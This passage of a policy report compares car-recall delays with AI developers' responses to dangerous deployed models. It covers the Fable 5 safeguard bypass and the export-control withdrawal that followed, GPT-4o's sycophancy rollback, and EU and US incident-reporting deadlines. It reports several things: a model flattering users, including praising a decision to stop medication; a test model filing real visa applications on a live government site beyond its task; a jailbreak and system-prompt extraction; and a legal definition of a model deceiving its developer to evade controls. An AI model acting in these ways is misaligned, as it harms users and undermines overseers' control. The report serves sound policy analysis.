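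NHTSA staff blamed delays on limited resources, a flood of correspondence, slow internal approvals and the time manufacturers took to answer questions. NHTSA's leaders also needed extra time to reject petitions tactfully. The defects office grew from 54 employees in 2016 to 88 in 2021, yet it opened about as many preliminary evaluations and engineering analyses per year as before. These counts may miss some of the new staff's work, since manufacturers often agree to a recall before NHTSA opens an investigation. In 2019, NHTSA oversaw 966 recalls and opened only 88 investigations.

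Informal cooperation between NHTSA and manufacturers sometimes delayed action. In one case, NHTSA gave a manufacturer three months to get more cars repaired under a service bulletin, without telling owners about the possible danger. NHTSA eventually opened an investigation, and the auditors concluded the informal approach had delayed the recall. In another case, NHTSA decided not to investigate because it assumed the manufacturer would act soon. Four months later, the manufacturer had done nothing and could not remember discussing the problem.

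Urgent cases could also wait a long time. The auditors looked at ten issues with the highest priority scores. More than eight months later, five were still under review, including three whose risk rating called for investigative action. The issues were 771 days old on average.

These problems were not new. An audit after the GM recalls had already criticised NHTSA's data analysis, staffing and training, according to Automotive Fleet's *DOT Audit Criticizes Federal Safety Investigations* (2015). Senate testimony by the Office of Inspector General lists reviews of the same NHTSA office going back to 2002.

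A slow investigation does not always delay a recall. In 290 of the 577 closed investigations that Damavandi and Astvansh studied, the manufacturer had recalled vehicles before NHTSA finished. Opening an investigation late is probably more harmful, because the manufacturer faces no formal questions until it opens. But 268 of the closed investigations (46%) led to no recall, so a rule that stopped sales whenever NHTSA opened an investigation would stop sales of many products that were never recalled.

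### What does delay cost?

Nobody has a good estimate of how many people are hurt for each extra day of delay. Death tolls for defects, such as the 37 deaths Roddel gives for Toyota's unintended acceleration, don't separate people who died before the company could have acted from those who died afterwards.

Damavandi and Astvansh's data give a rough idea of how reported injuries and deaths increase while NHTSA investigates. When an investigation opened, NHTSA and the manufacturer together had reports of about six injuries and 0.34 deaths on average. By the time it closed, the averages were eight injuries and one death. Some of the later reports may concern old accidents that came to light only because NHTSA asked, and a few terrible cases pull up the average. The comparison therefore doesn't show how many deaths a faster investigation would have prevented, and Damavandi and Astvansh leave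 estimating the harm per day to other researchers.

The harm from delay also depends on how many people use the product. Suppose a company has 500,000 faulty cars on the road and each has a one in ten million chance per day of injuring someone. That is one injury every 20 days, or about 29 injuries over the average 579 days from awareness to recall. With 5,000 cars, the same delay would probably injure nobody. This is a reason to act faster on widely used products, even when the risk to each user is tiny.

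Delay can also cost shareholders money. Eilert and colleagues found that stock returns were worse when a manufacturer took longer to recall after NHTSA opened an investigation. This is compatible with *Hiding in the Herd*, since a company might save money by waiting two weeks for a rival to recall first but lose money by resisting a public investigation for a year. Again, this is only a correlation. Companies that resist for a year may have more expensive defects, and investors could be reacting to the defects rather than the delay.

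### Which findings apply to AI developers?

Waiting for a root cause is probably an even bigger problem for AI developers, because they may never find out exactly why a model gives a dangerous answer. A developer that insists on an explanation before acting could wait indefinitely, even though it can filter the answers or switch off the feature without one.

Developers may also rely on users to catch faults, as device managers relied on physicians. This is sometimes reasonable, for example when a programmer tests the model's code before running it. But it doesn't protect against jailbreaks, because the user wants the dangerous answer. It also works badly for a fault like GPT-4o's sycophancy, because the people the model flatters may be the least likely to notice.

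The penalty for going first could affect AI developers if one jailbreak works on several companies' models. The first company to announce it would get most of the bad publicity, while its rivals could quietly fix their own models. If AI developers behave like carmakers, one that has just launched a model may be especially tempted to wait. Neither effect depends on factories or dealers, but nobody has shown that either delays AI developers.

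Other findings depend on physical supply chains. Food manufacturers' response times varied with their distance from the supplier, and carmakers based abroad recalled cars sooner if they bought their parts in North America. Neither finding has an obvious equivalent for a hosted model. Retailers recalled toys faster than toy companies did, perhaps because they were closer to customers. A business that builds an app on someone else's model may likewise hear complaints before the model's developer does, but it can withdraw only its own app.

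Recall delays are a poor guide to how long AI developers should need to act. Carmakers have to trace vehicles, order parts and arrange repairs, while OpenAI replaced GPT-4o for every user in about a day. If the developer of a hosted model took 579 days to act on a danger it knew about, mailing notices or waiting for parts could not explain the delay.

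## What have AI developers done when a deployed model proved dangerous?

In two well-documented cases, an AI developer dealt with a dangerous model within days. OpenAI replaced its sycophantic GPT-4o update about five days after the release began. Anthropic withdrew Claude Fable 5 on its fourth day in public use, though under a government order that Anthropic thought was wrong. Later steps took longer. Anthropic needed 19 days to bring Fable 5 back, and longer still to stop its safeguards from blocking so many harmless requests. OpenAI kept GPT-4o in ChatGPT until February 2026.

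### What Anthropic released

Anthropic offered Claude Mythos 5 only to vetted organisations for defensive work, because the model finds and exploits software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the same model with much stronger safeguards, to the public.

Anthropic layered its safeguards. It trained the model to refuse dangerous requests, added classifiers to block them, and kept customers' data for 30 days to study jailbreaks and misuse. In the month before launch, it doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on the problem. Its own staff, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and private testers spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards. None found a universal jailbreak, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

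The testers did find jailbreaks, however. CNAS notes that within hours the UK institute had one that worked in single exchanges, and within days had extended it to longer tasks that the model carries out as an agent. Anthropic said at launch that more would be found, but judged the safeguards "robust enough for a general release". So a bypass was expected, but Anthropic and the government had no agreed standard for how serious one had to be before the model was withdrawn.

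### From launch to withdrawal

The sequence below combines Anthropic's statement, Willison's log and two press reconstructions: Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) and Herrera and Nolan's *The week that changed AI* (2026). Times are US Eastern.

| When | What happened |
|---|---|
| Tuesday 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to selected partners |
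| 9–11 June | Amazon researchers find a way past Fable 5's safeguards and tell Anthropic |
| Thursday 11 June | Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, tells Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent |
| Thursday evening to Friday morning | At least five other companies call senior officials |
| Friday 12 June, 1 p.m. | By Anthropic's account, officials give it 90 minutes to take both models down |
| 5:21 p.m. | The Commerce Department's directive arrives |
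| 9:01 p.m. | Willison can still use Fable 5 |
| 9:59 p.m. | Willison's access ends |

Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, so it had little obvious reason to want the model withdrawn. Its chief executive, Jassy, gave the government the warning by phone. Herrera and Nolan report that he raised the matter during a scheduled call with the White House about something else, while Politico's source said that the government had asked Amazon for its opinion of the model (Nolan, 2026, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*).

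Nine hours passed between the 1 p.m. call and the end of Willison's access. Most of that time presumably went to arguing and working out what the letter required. Even so, attackers had less than four days to use the bypass on Fable 5, counting from the earliest warning.

Anthropic went straight from taking no new measures to withdrawing the model entirely. Both sides described to reporters a choice between fixing the bypass, pausing access and removing the model. Neither side mentioned a cruder restriction, such as sending every cybersecurity request to an older model for a week. Anthropic was already doing something similar with biology, since Fable 5 launched with almost all biology requests blocked. A similar block on cybersecurity might not have caught the bypass, which had already got past one set of classifiers, but engineers could have quickly tested whether it did.

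### Why every user lost access

An export control restricts the transfer of sensitive goods or technology to foreigners. US rules also count giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country as an export. The letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick therefore required government approval before anyone abroad, or any foreign national anywhere, could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone.

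This was an odd way to address the danger that officials described. If Anthropic had been able to check passports, American criminals could have kept using the bypass, while security staff in allied countries would have lost access to the model. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter relied on powers never designed for publicly accessible AI systems, particularly those people can reach only through an API. API users send text and get text back, but never receive the model itself.

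Anthropic's other models, such as Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available, so most customers had a fallback. But some users already relied on Fable 5. The British MP Al Carns said that hospitals, companies and researchers in the UK were using it when it became unavailable. Mythos 5's users, which were organisations looking for weaknesses in important software, also lost access, although Amazon's report concerned Fable 5's safeguards.

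### Did officials ask for a fix first?

The two sides disagree about what happened before the order.

| | Officials' account | Anthropic's account |
|---|---|---|
| Before the release | They told Anthropic that Fable 5 would be the first test of a new executive order on AI security | It told the government about the launch several times and received explicit approval |
| Friday morning | They spent hours trying to get Anthropic to pull the model | It had no warning of a national security threat before the call that set the 90-minute deadline |
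| The danger | A trusted partner had found a jailbreak | Officials gave no details in that call |
| The response | Chief executive Dario Amodei called the jailbreak minor and refused to fix it | It never refused to fix anything |
| Reaching Amodei | Staff said that he was at a wellness retreat and out of reach | There was no retreat, and executives were in touch within 15 minutes |

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, made the most specific accusation. He wrote that the administration asked Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model, that Amodei refused, and that the administration then reluctantly issued the order. Semafor's *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reports the same claim. Most of the other details come from unnamed people with a stake in the dispute, who spoke to Axios, Fortune and Fox Business. Fox Business' *Trump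 admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports both the retreat story and the denial.

The two sides disagree about whether officials spent hours on the phone with Anthropic before 1 p.m., which call records would show. The alleged refusal is harder to verify. Both sides agree that Amodei argued the bypass was narrow. In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), a person familiar with the administration's thinking described the company's opening position as "this is not a real issue". Anthropic may have thought it was debating how urgent a fix was, while officials thought it was declining to make one. In its statement that night, Anthropic argued at length that the bypass was minor and announced no fix, which fits this reading.

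But if Anthropic had only 90 minutes to act, as it says, it could at most have paused the model or restricted it crudely. The classifier it eventually built took up to 18 days. A person familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that a pause would have been enough to avoid the order. Without the order, Anthropic would have kept control over how to restore access, and for whom.

### How serious was the bypass?

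Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. Anthropic replied that the vulnerabilities were simple and already known. Over the next two weeks, it ran the same tasks on other models. Less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, at least eight, could write the same exploit code.

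Anthropic shared the report with Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security. She told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with its contents. Officials, however, believed that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked the model's full cyberattack abilities, according to Fox Business, which gives no technical evidence for this. Anthropic believed the government had received only one potential jailbreak. It is still unclear whether the other five companies had found something separate.

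Part of the disagreement was about what to measure. Anthropic compared the answers the bypass had produced with answers anyone could get elsewhere. Officials seem to have been considering everything the safeguards held back. A bypass on a weak model can unlock only weak abilities, whereas one on Fable 5 might be a first step towards unlocking those of Mythos. An administration official told Axios that other models did not pose the same threat because they had not passed the bar that Mythos set.

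Anthropic's comparison can't fully resolve that worry, because it covers only the examples in Amazon's report. Someone also needed to test variations of the technique on more dangerous tasks. Anthropic says that the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, and that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's office for testing AI models, examined both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. CAISI is part of the department that issued the order, so it had no reason to flatter Anthropic, but we know its opinion only from a post Anthropic published the day the controls ended.

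On the published evidence, Anthropic was probably right about this particular bypass. But officials had to decide on a Friday afternoon, before anyone had finished those tests. They believed they already had proof, according to a Politico report summarised by IAPP, the privacy professionals' association.

The bypass may not have been the government's only concern. Weeks earlier, Anthropic had told officials that it was extending access to Mythos to about 50 organisations beyond the 111 they had approved. One was a South Korean telecommunications firm that the administration suspected of links to China. Anthropic cut the firm off soon after officials asked, according to a source close to the company. This was the mildest kind of response because it restricted only one user. Officials and Anthropic disagree about whether officials had to threaten export controls to get the firm removed.

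The Washington Post reported that the National Security Agency was pressing for emergency controls before Fable 5 came out. Semafor's sources said the government also suspected that a Chinese-linked group had already used Amazon's bypass, though it was unclear on what evidence. Anthropic said the White House never raised Chinese access with it. If this suspicion influenced the order, even a perfect fix on Friday afternoon might not have prevented it.

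### How Fable 5 came back

Senior Anthropic engineers were in Washington by Sunday 14 June, but by Tuesday the talks had stalled. Officials reportedly wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass, which many specialists think no developer can currently provide.

The government later accepted less than it had wanted. On 26 June it let Anthropic restore Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, to more than 100 US companies and federal agencies (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Mythos 5 presumably returned first because officials knew who would be using it. On 30 June the Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 became available to the public again the next day.

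Fable 5 returned with the new classifier, which blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases but also interrupts routine programming work more often. When the classifier blocks a request, the user sees a notice and Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. Anthropic says some information still gets through in a very small fraction of cases, but not in enough detail to help an attacker.

It is hard to tell why the US let the model return. The classifier dealt with the reported technique, but *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the decision as an exchange, in which Anthropic promised to look for security risks and address them, help write standards for future models, and report malicious activity to the government. Lutnick said that officials had spent two weeks ensuring the model's "alignment" with US interests. A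 car dealer knows that a recalled new car can be sold once it has been repaired, but another AI developer in Anthropic's position would not know whether to start with a classifier or with promises.

### An order without a procedure

Anthropic's critics and defenders largely agreed that the government needed a better process. CNAS wants CAISI and the National Security Agency to run a permanent one. Staff would receive each reported jailbreak, reproduce it, try variants, test it on other companies' models and judge its severity. The response could then range from a patch or identity checks on users to an end to public access. Trying the bypass on other models in the first few hours would have tested Anthropic's main argument before the order went out.

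Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* traces the gap in federal oversight to earlier decisions. In January 2025 the Trump administration scrapped a scheme for the Commerce Department to collect the results of developers' attacks on their own models. Its executive order of 2 June 2026 restored federal oversight but made it voluntary. Ten days later, a company disagreed with officials, who had no way to compel it under the voluntary framework.

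Anthropic says the letter contained no specifics and that officials had described the evidence only verbally. NHTSA, by contrast, has to hear a manufacturer's side before it can order a recall. A hearing lasting weeks would come too late to stop attackers from exploiting a jailbreak the same night, so an AI regulator would need the power to act first. The law could still require it to give its reasons within a day or two and to name the conditions for lifting the order. Anthropic supports giving the government the power to block unsafe models, provided a law sets out a transparent and fair process.

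A sudden order can also discourage people from reporting problems, which was Judge's objection to automatic stop sales. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that AI companies might become less open with the government about their models. An Amazon engineer told Herrera and Nolan that colleagues were joking about having "snitched" on Anthropic. Nobody has shown that reports fell afterwards, but a researcher who finds a minor bypass now has to consider that hundreds of millions of people might lose the model if they report it.

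Developers might also remove skills that cyber defenders rely on, security specialists told Axios in *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). Adam Gleave, who heads the AI safety research group FAR.AI, said in Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026) that attackers could turn to whichever model had the weakest protection, and called the government's approach "very ad hoc".

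The government now does some of its scrutiny before models are released. Officials required a preview of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models before their wider launch in July, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, an account from the education company DeepLearning.AI. But some officials still find the emergency power attractive. In October, the Pentagon official Emil Michael argued that export controls could keep AI companies in line (Stan, 2026, *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*).

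### Making the safeguards less blunt

Within days of Fable 5's return, users complained that it refused basic biology questions and restricted coding tasks more than before. Anthropic said it would try to distinguish misuse from legitimate requests better over the coming weeks. How long this took is useful evidence of how long a broad emergency restriction may last, because a developer has to keep it in place until something more precise is ready.

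Anthropic's tests before launch suggested that Fable 5 could substantially help someone develop a biological weapon. Anthropic did not yet have a classifier that could reliably tell requests for such help from ordinary medical or school questions, so it sent nearly all biology questions to a weaker model instead. Waiting for a better classifier would have delayed the launch by weeks or months.

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains how the company narrowed the block. Staff rewrote the classifier's rules to describe harmless uses in detail and asked a range of experts to comment. They then produced new training examples from the revised rules, retrained the classifier and checked that it still caught dangerous requests. Anthropic released the new version on 7 August, 59 days after launch. In the company's tests, it cut the number of biology requests sent to the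 weaker model by about 85%. Fable 5 still does not handle professional work in fields such as virology and toxicology, where the same knowledge can be used to make vaccines or weapons.

Changes to the cybersecurity safeguards took longer. With the next version of the model, Fable 5.1, they intervened about 60% less often per session of Anthropic's programming tool, according to the company's *Made with Fable 5.1*. Some of this drop came from more accurate classifiers and some from new rules that allow Fable 5.1 to look for software vulnerabilities, though it still passes requests to exploit them to other models. A drop in interventions alone therefore doesn't show that a classifier has become better at telling good requests from bad ones.

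Finding vulnerabilities was most of what Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to do. The government treated this as a security threat in June, but under the changed rules Anthropic offered it as a feature later that year. Moussouris had predicted that any fix would make the model less useful to defenders, and the fix apparently did so for a few months.

### GPT-4o: acting before finding the cause

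OpenAI's handling of GPT-4o in April 2025 was a simpler case, because no government was involved and the company agreed it had made a mistake. On Sunday 27 April its chief executive, Sam Altman, said publicly that recent updates had made the model "too sycophant-y and annoying", as CTV News reported. OpenAI changed the model's prompt late that night and rolled the model back over the next two days. On Tuesday Altman said more fixes were coming.

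The update combined several changes, each of which looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone. One used the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT as a training signal, which taught the model to give answers people liked. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main training signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy before launch. It tried the model on a small group of users, who seemed to like it, but one would expect users to like a sycophantic model too.

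OpenAI dealt with the problem several days before it published its full explanation on 2 May, and even then it had only an early theory of the cause. GM, by contrast, spent more than a year looking for a complete explanation of its ignition switch fault. A developer can roll back a model without knowing which recent change caused the problem, because a rollback reverses them all at once. OpenAI also had a recent version of the same model to restore. Anthropic had no earlier version of Fable, so it could only go back to less capable models.

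The first notice, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. If one in 100,000 of them acted on harmful advice from the update, that would be 5,000 people, so even a few days can matter. Users reported that the model had praised a decision to stop taking medication and told someone they were a messenger from God.

### What the rollback left undone

A rollback protects people from further bad answers but does not warn those who have already acted on one, such as someone who stopped taking medicine on the model's advice. Recall law requires a carmaker to write to each owner, whereas OpenAI published blog posts, which the people most affected may never have seen. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), by four former US government technologists, asks how the company told users that they had received faulty answers. OpenAI could presumably have shown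 a message in ChatGPT to everyone who had used the faulty version.

The brief also found no independent check of the repair. OpenAI had promised to test for sycophancy, to block a launch over concerns about a model's behaviour even if it could not measure them, and to give willing users early access to report problems. Three months later, it had published only general summaries of its fixes. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, argued in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now* that the company had not run the right tests, and asked whether the product had really improved. Fortune (2025) reports that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted the hidden system prompts from before and after the rollback and compared them.

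The problem also appears to have been older and wider than the update. The Georgetown brief cites a New York Times investigation into people whose delusions ChatGPT had encouraged, one of whom died after charging at police with a knife. The brief does not tie these cases to the five days in April, so they are weak evidence of the harm the update did and better evidence that restoring the previous version left a good deal of sycophancy in place. Stanford researcher Sanmi Koyejo told Fortune that fully solving the problem would require substantial changes to how developers build and train models.

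### Retiring a model that people loved

Removing GPT-4o altogether was much harder than rolling it back. OpenAI first retired the model when it launched GPT-5, then restored it after paying users objected. OpenAI (2026) says these users wanted more time to move their work to other models and preferred GPT-4o for some uses. The Decoder reports that Altman later said some users loved the model and that it was causing others harm they did not want.

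OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, 290 days after the rollback. By then only 0.1% of users chose it on a given day, but that could still mean hundreds of thousands of people, some of whom believed they were in romantic relationships with it. More than 20,000 people signed petitions against the removal. The users most upset by a withdrawal may also be among those the model harms, so their protests are not necessarily a sign that the model is safe.

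The removal was also incomplete. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, other companies could still use GPT-4o through the API and build it into their products. The removal reduced the number of people exposed to GPT-4o's faults, but OpenAI presented it as part of a routine retirement of several old models, not as a safety measure.

### The responses compared

The table treats Fable 5's biology block as a separate case, because Anthropic imposed it before release and narrowed it later.

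| Case | First warning | First interim measure | Final measure | Who verified it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5, cybersecurity | Amazon's report, between 9 and 11 June 2026 | Withdrawal on 12 June, under a government order | New classifier, with public access restored on 1 July | CAISI, according to Anthropic |
| Fable 5, biology | Anthropic's own tests before launch | Block on almost all biology requests from 9 June 2026 | Narrower classifier on 7 August, with some professional research still blocked | Anthropic |
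| GPT-4o | Testers' unease before launch, then users' complaints from 24 to 27 April 2025 | New system prompt late on 27 April | Rollback, complete around 29 April; removal from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026 | OpenAI, with no independent check by July 2025, according to Georgetown Law |

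## Which deadlines already bind AI developers?

As of December 2026, AI laws in the European Union, California and New York give developers between 24 hours and 15 days to report a serious incident. None sets a number of days for making the model safe, although some use words such as "immediately" when they require a developer to correct or withdraw a dangerous product. New York's law and the EU's firmest requirement to fix a dangerous product have not yet taken effect.

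### High-risk systems in the EU

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for AI systems and for the general-purpose models inside them. High-risk systems do sensitive work, such as identifying people from a distance or assisting courts, or serve as safety components in products such as medical devices.

The European Commission's *Article 20*, the official text of that part of the Act, sets out the duty to repair these systems. A provider, the company that puts the system on the market, must "immediately" correct, withdraw, disable or recall the system if it has reason to consider that the system breaks the Act's rules. As with CPSC's rule for household goods, the company can't gain time by delaying its own decision about whether there is a problem. "Immediately" could be stricter than any fixed deadline, but a company that takes three weeks can argue that nobody could have acted sooner, and the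 regulator then has to show otherwise.

Article 20 does not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a set of amendments adopted in July, postponed it to 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses and 2 August 2028 for safety components. The high-risk rules will cover systems already on the market by then only if their design later changes significantly, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A company that sells a face-recognition system to private customers in November 2027 could therefore stay outside Article 20 for years, and would have a reason to avoid significant design changes.

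Reporting has firmer deadlines. Under the European Commission's *Article 73*, a provider must report a serious incident within 15 days of learning of it, within ten if someone has died, and within two if the incident seriously and irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure. It must report sooner if it establishes a likely link to its system sooner, and the first report can be incomplete. The provider must then investigate and take corrective action "without delay", but Article 73 doesn't set a number of days for this. The regulator must take appropriate measures within seven days of receiving the report.

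Article 73 also protects evidence. While investigating, a provider must tell the authorities before it alters the system in a way that could affect later analysis of the causes. GM's unchanged part number shows why this is useful. The rule need not slow an emergency fix much, because the provider doesn't need the authorities' permission and can keep a copy of the faulty version.

According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 113*, most of the Act, including Article 73, has applied since 2 August 2026. But the rules that classify systems as high-risk start with Article 20, so Article 73 probably applies to almost nothing until December 2027.

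### General-purpose models in the EU

GPT-4o and Claude Fable 5 are general-purpose models. The Act places extra duties on the developers of such models if the models pose "systemic risk", which roughly means that they are as capable as the most advanced models and could cause large-scale harm. Article 55 requires these developers to report serious incidents and possible corrective measures "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models.

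The *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) gives developers that sign it two days to report serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights. Signing is optional, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) notes that developers may show compliance in other ways. Even so, the Commission's incident form follows the code's list of required information, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents* (2025).

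The code's deadline runs from when the developer becomes aware that its model was involved, whereas Article 73's runs from when the provider or the system's user learns of the incident. These two dates could be far apart for a hosted model. A developer might read about an attack on a hospital in the news and discover only weeks later that the attacker had used its model.

The first report must cover what the developer has done or intends to do about the incident, "if anything". It doesn't need to include a root cause analysis, so the developer can't wait to understand the fault before reporting. Until the incident is resolved, the developer must send an update at least every four weeks. The final report is due 60 days after the incident is resolved, which the code defines as the developer having adopted corrective measures, so this deadline doesn't limit how long the repair takes. A developer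 that took a year to adopt them would have to send about a dozen updates but would not have missed a deadline.

Another part of the code comes closer to setting a deadline for the repair. A developer may keep a model on the market only if it judges the systemic risks acceptable. Otherwise it must restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary, add safeguards and reassess the risk before proceeding. A strict reading allows no grace period. But the developer makes the judgement, so it can postpone these steps by delaying that judgement, just as a carmaker can by putting off its determination. After an incident or near miss that undermines its earlier judgement, the developer only has to update its safety report within "a reasonable amount of time".

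*Article 93* of the EU AI Act also allows the European Commission to request that a developer reduce a systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Commission has had this power since 2 August 2026. It may talk to the developer first and make any promises the developer offers binding, but the article sets no timetable for either of them.

The July amendments give the AI Office a more precise tool for systems whose maker also trained the underlying model, such as a developer's own chatbot. The office can order the company to comply by a set deadline and charge a penalty for each day it is late. The maximum daily penalty is 5% of average daily turnover, or €5 million for a company with an annual turnover of €36.5 billion. Unlike the penalty in the GM case, which was capped at $35 million, this one grows until the company complies.

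Such an order would set a real deadline for repairs, but it would come late, because the AI Office must first reach preliminary findings and send them to the company. If a national regulator asks the office to look into a case, the office has up to four months to say whether it will.

One EU rule deals directly with safeguard failures. Since 2 December 2026, the Act has banned companies from marketing systems that foreseeably produce child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images of people without their consent, unless the systems have reasonable safeguards. Under the amendments' explanatory text, companies should also take adequate corrective measures when someone reports a way around those safeguards, even if no one has traced a particular injury to it. This applies only to these kinds of content, and the text again sets no deadline in days.

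### California and New York

The two state laws cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and both deal with "critical safety incidents". AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a copy of California's law, lists four kinds:

- Someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights without permission, and this leads to death or injury.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
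- A catastrophic risk materialises. The law defines this as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely.

Only the last of the four kinds of incident can occur without anyone having been harmed. A developer must report an incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The 24-hour deadline applies only to incidents of these four kinds.

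New York's RAISE Act uses the same four kinds of incident and the same 24-hour rule, but sets a 72-hour deadline in place of the 15-day one. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which rewrote the RAISE Act, starts the 72 hours when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. This combines the triggers for carmakers and household goods, so a developer gains nothing by delaying its determination. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a law firm's summary, the governor signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, and the act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

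New York can fine a large developer up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A company with $10 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 million in under an hour, so the fine alone is unlikely to change its behaviour.

Outsiders will find it hard to check whether a repair followed an incident report. California and New York exempt these reports from public records law and will publish only anonymised summaries, starting in January 2027 in California and a year later in New York. Illinois has also enacted a law with incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

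| Rule | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Must the developer have fixed anything by then? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **EU AI Act** | | | | |
| Article 20, from December 2027 or August 2028 | Reason to consider that a high-risk system breaks the Act | "Immediately" | Distributors and business users, plus regulators if there is a risk | Yes, but with no number of days |
| Article 73 | Serious incident with a high-risk system | 2, 10 or 15 days | National regulator or AI Office | No, corrective action follows "without delay" |
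| Article 55 | Serious incident with a systemic-risk model | "Without undue delay" | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | No |
| Article 93 | Commission requests a measure | None in the article | Not a reporting duty | Whatever the Commission requests |
| **EU Code of Practice (optional)** | | | | |
| First report | Serious incident involving the model | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | No |
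| Updates | Incident still unresolved | At least every 4 weeks | Same | No |
| Final report | Incident resolved | 60 days | Same | The deadline starts only after the fix |
| **US states** | | | | |
| California | Discovery of a critical safety incident | 15 days | Office of Emergency Services | No |
| New York, from 1 January 2027 | Determination, or facts supporting a reasonable belief | 72 hours | Office in the Department of Financial Services | No |
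| Both states | Critical safety incident with imminent risk to life or of serious injury | 24 hours | Suitable authority, such as the police | No |

### Would these rules have covered recent cases?

Amazon's bypass of Fable 5 would probably not have triggered a report under either of the state laws or the code, because nobody had established that it had hurt anyone. If Anthropic had seen good evidence that an attacker had used the bypass for a serious breach, the code's five-day deadline would have applied.

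California's definition of catastrophic risk would also have weakened one of Anthropic's arguments. It excludes information that people can get from a source other than a foundation model, the law's term for a general-purpose AI model. The fact that rival models could find the same software flaws would therefore not have counted, though the fact that the flaws were already publicly known might have.

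The GPT-4o update came out before the code existed. Under the code, if the update had made a user seriously ill, for example by encouraging them to stop taking medication, OpenAI would have had 15 days to report it after learning of the model's role. OpenAI reversed the update in five days. When a developer can reverse a fault that quickly, a report on day 15 helps explain what happened but doesn't shorten the time users are exposed.

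Suppose that, in the invented case from the first section, an attacker had used the jailbreak on day 6 to break into a hospital's network, and the developer had discovered this in its logs on day 11. The code would require a report by day 16. The developer could meet every numbered deadline by reporting that it intended to retrain the model and sending one update before the retrained version was ready on day 60, even if it left the jailbreak working until then. It would break the code only if it had judged the risk unacceptable and kept the model available anyway. In California and New York it would probably owe no report, even if a patient had died, because a person carried out the attack and the harm was far below the catastrophic threshold.

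### New federal demands since June 2026

A draft bill in Congress could suspend state rules like these (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Another bill, introduced in the House on 25 June, would make developers report dangerous capabilities (PYMNTS, *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity*, 2026). Its trigger would be more useful than the states', because a developer could discover a capability before anyone is hurt. House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, including one with incident reporting, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

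The White House has moved faster. In October, Anthropic disclosed that a model it was testing had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website. The model was supposed to fill in a practice form, but when that form failed to load, it found the real one. None of the applications went through and the incidents caused no injury, so probably neither state law would have required a report. The White House's new Super Intelligence Force responded that developers must immediately disclose incidents and move quickly to remedy any harm (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*).

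This demand applies to fixing the problem as well as reporting it, but "quickly" sets no specific deadline, and the statement's legal force is unclear. The task force put Emil Michael in charge of designing the reporting process. He is the Pentagon official who argued that export controls could keep AI companies in line, so a developer may wonder whether reporting early will bring help or an order like the one in June. In the same month, three federal agencies published practices for responding to incidents, as Hoefer also notes, but they are voluntary.

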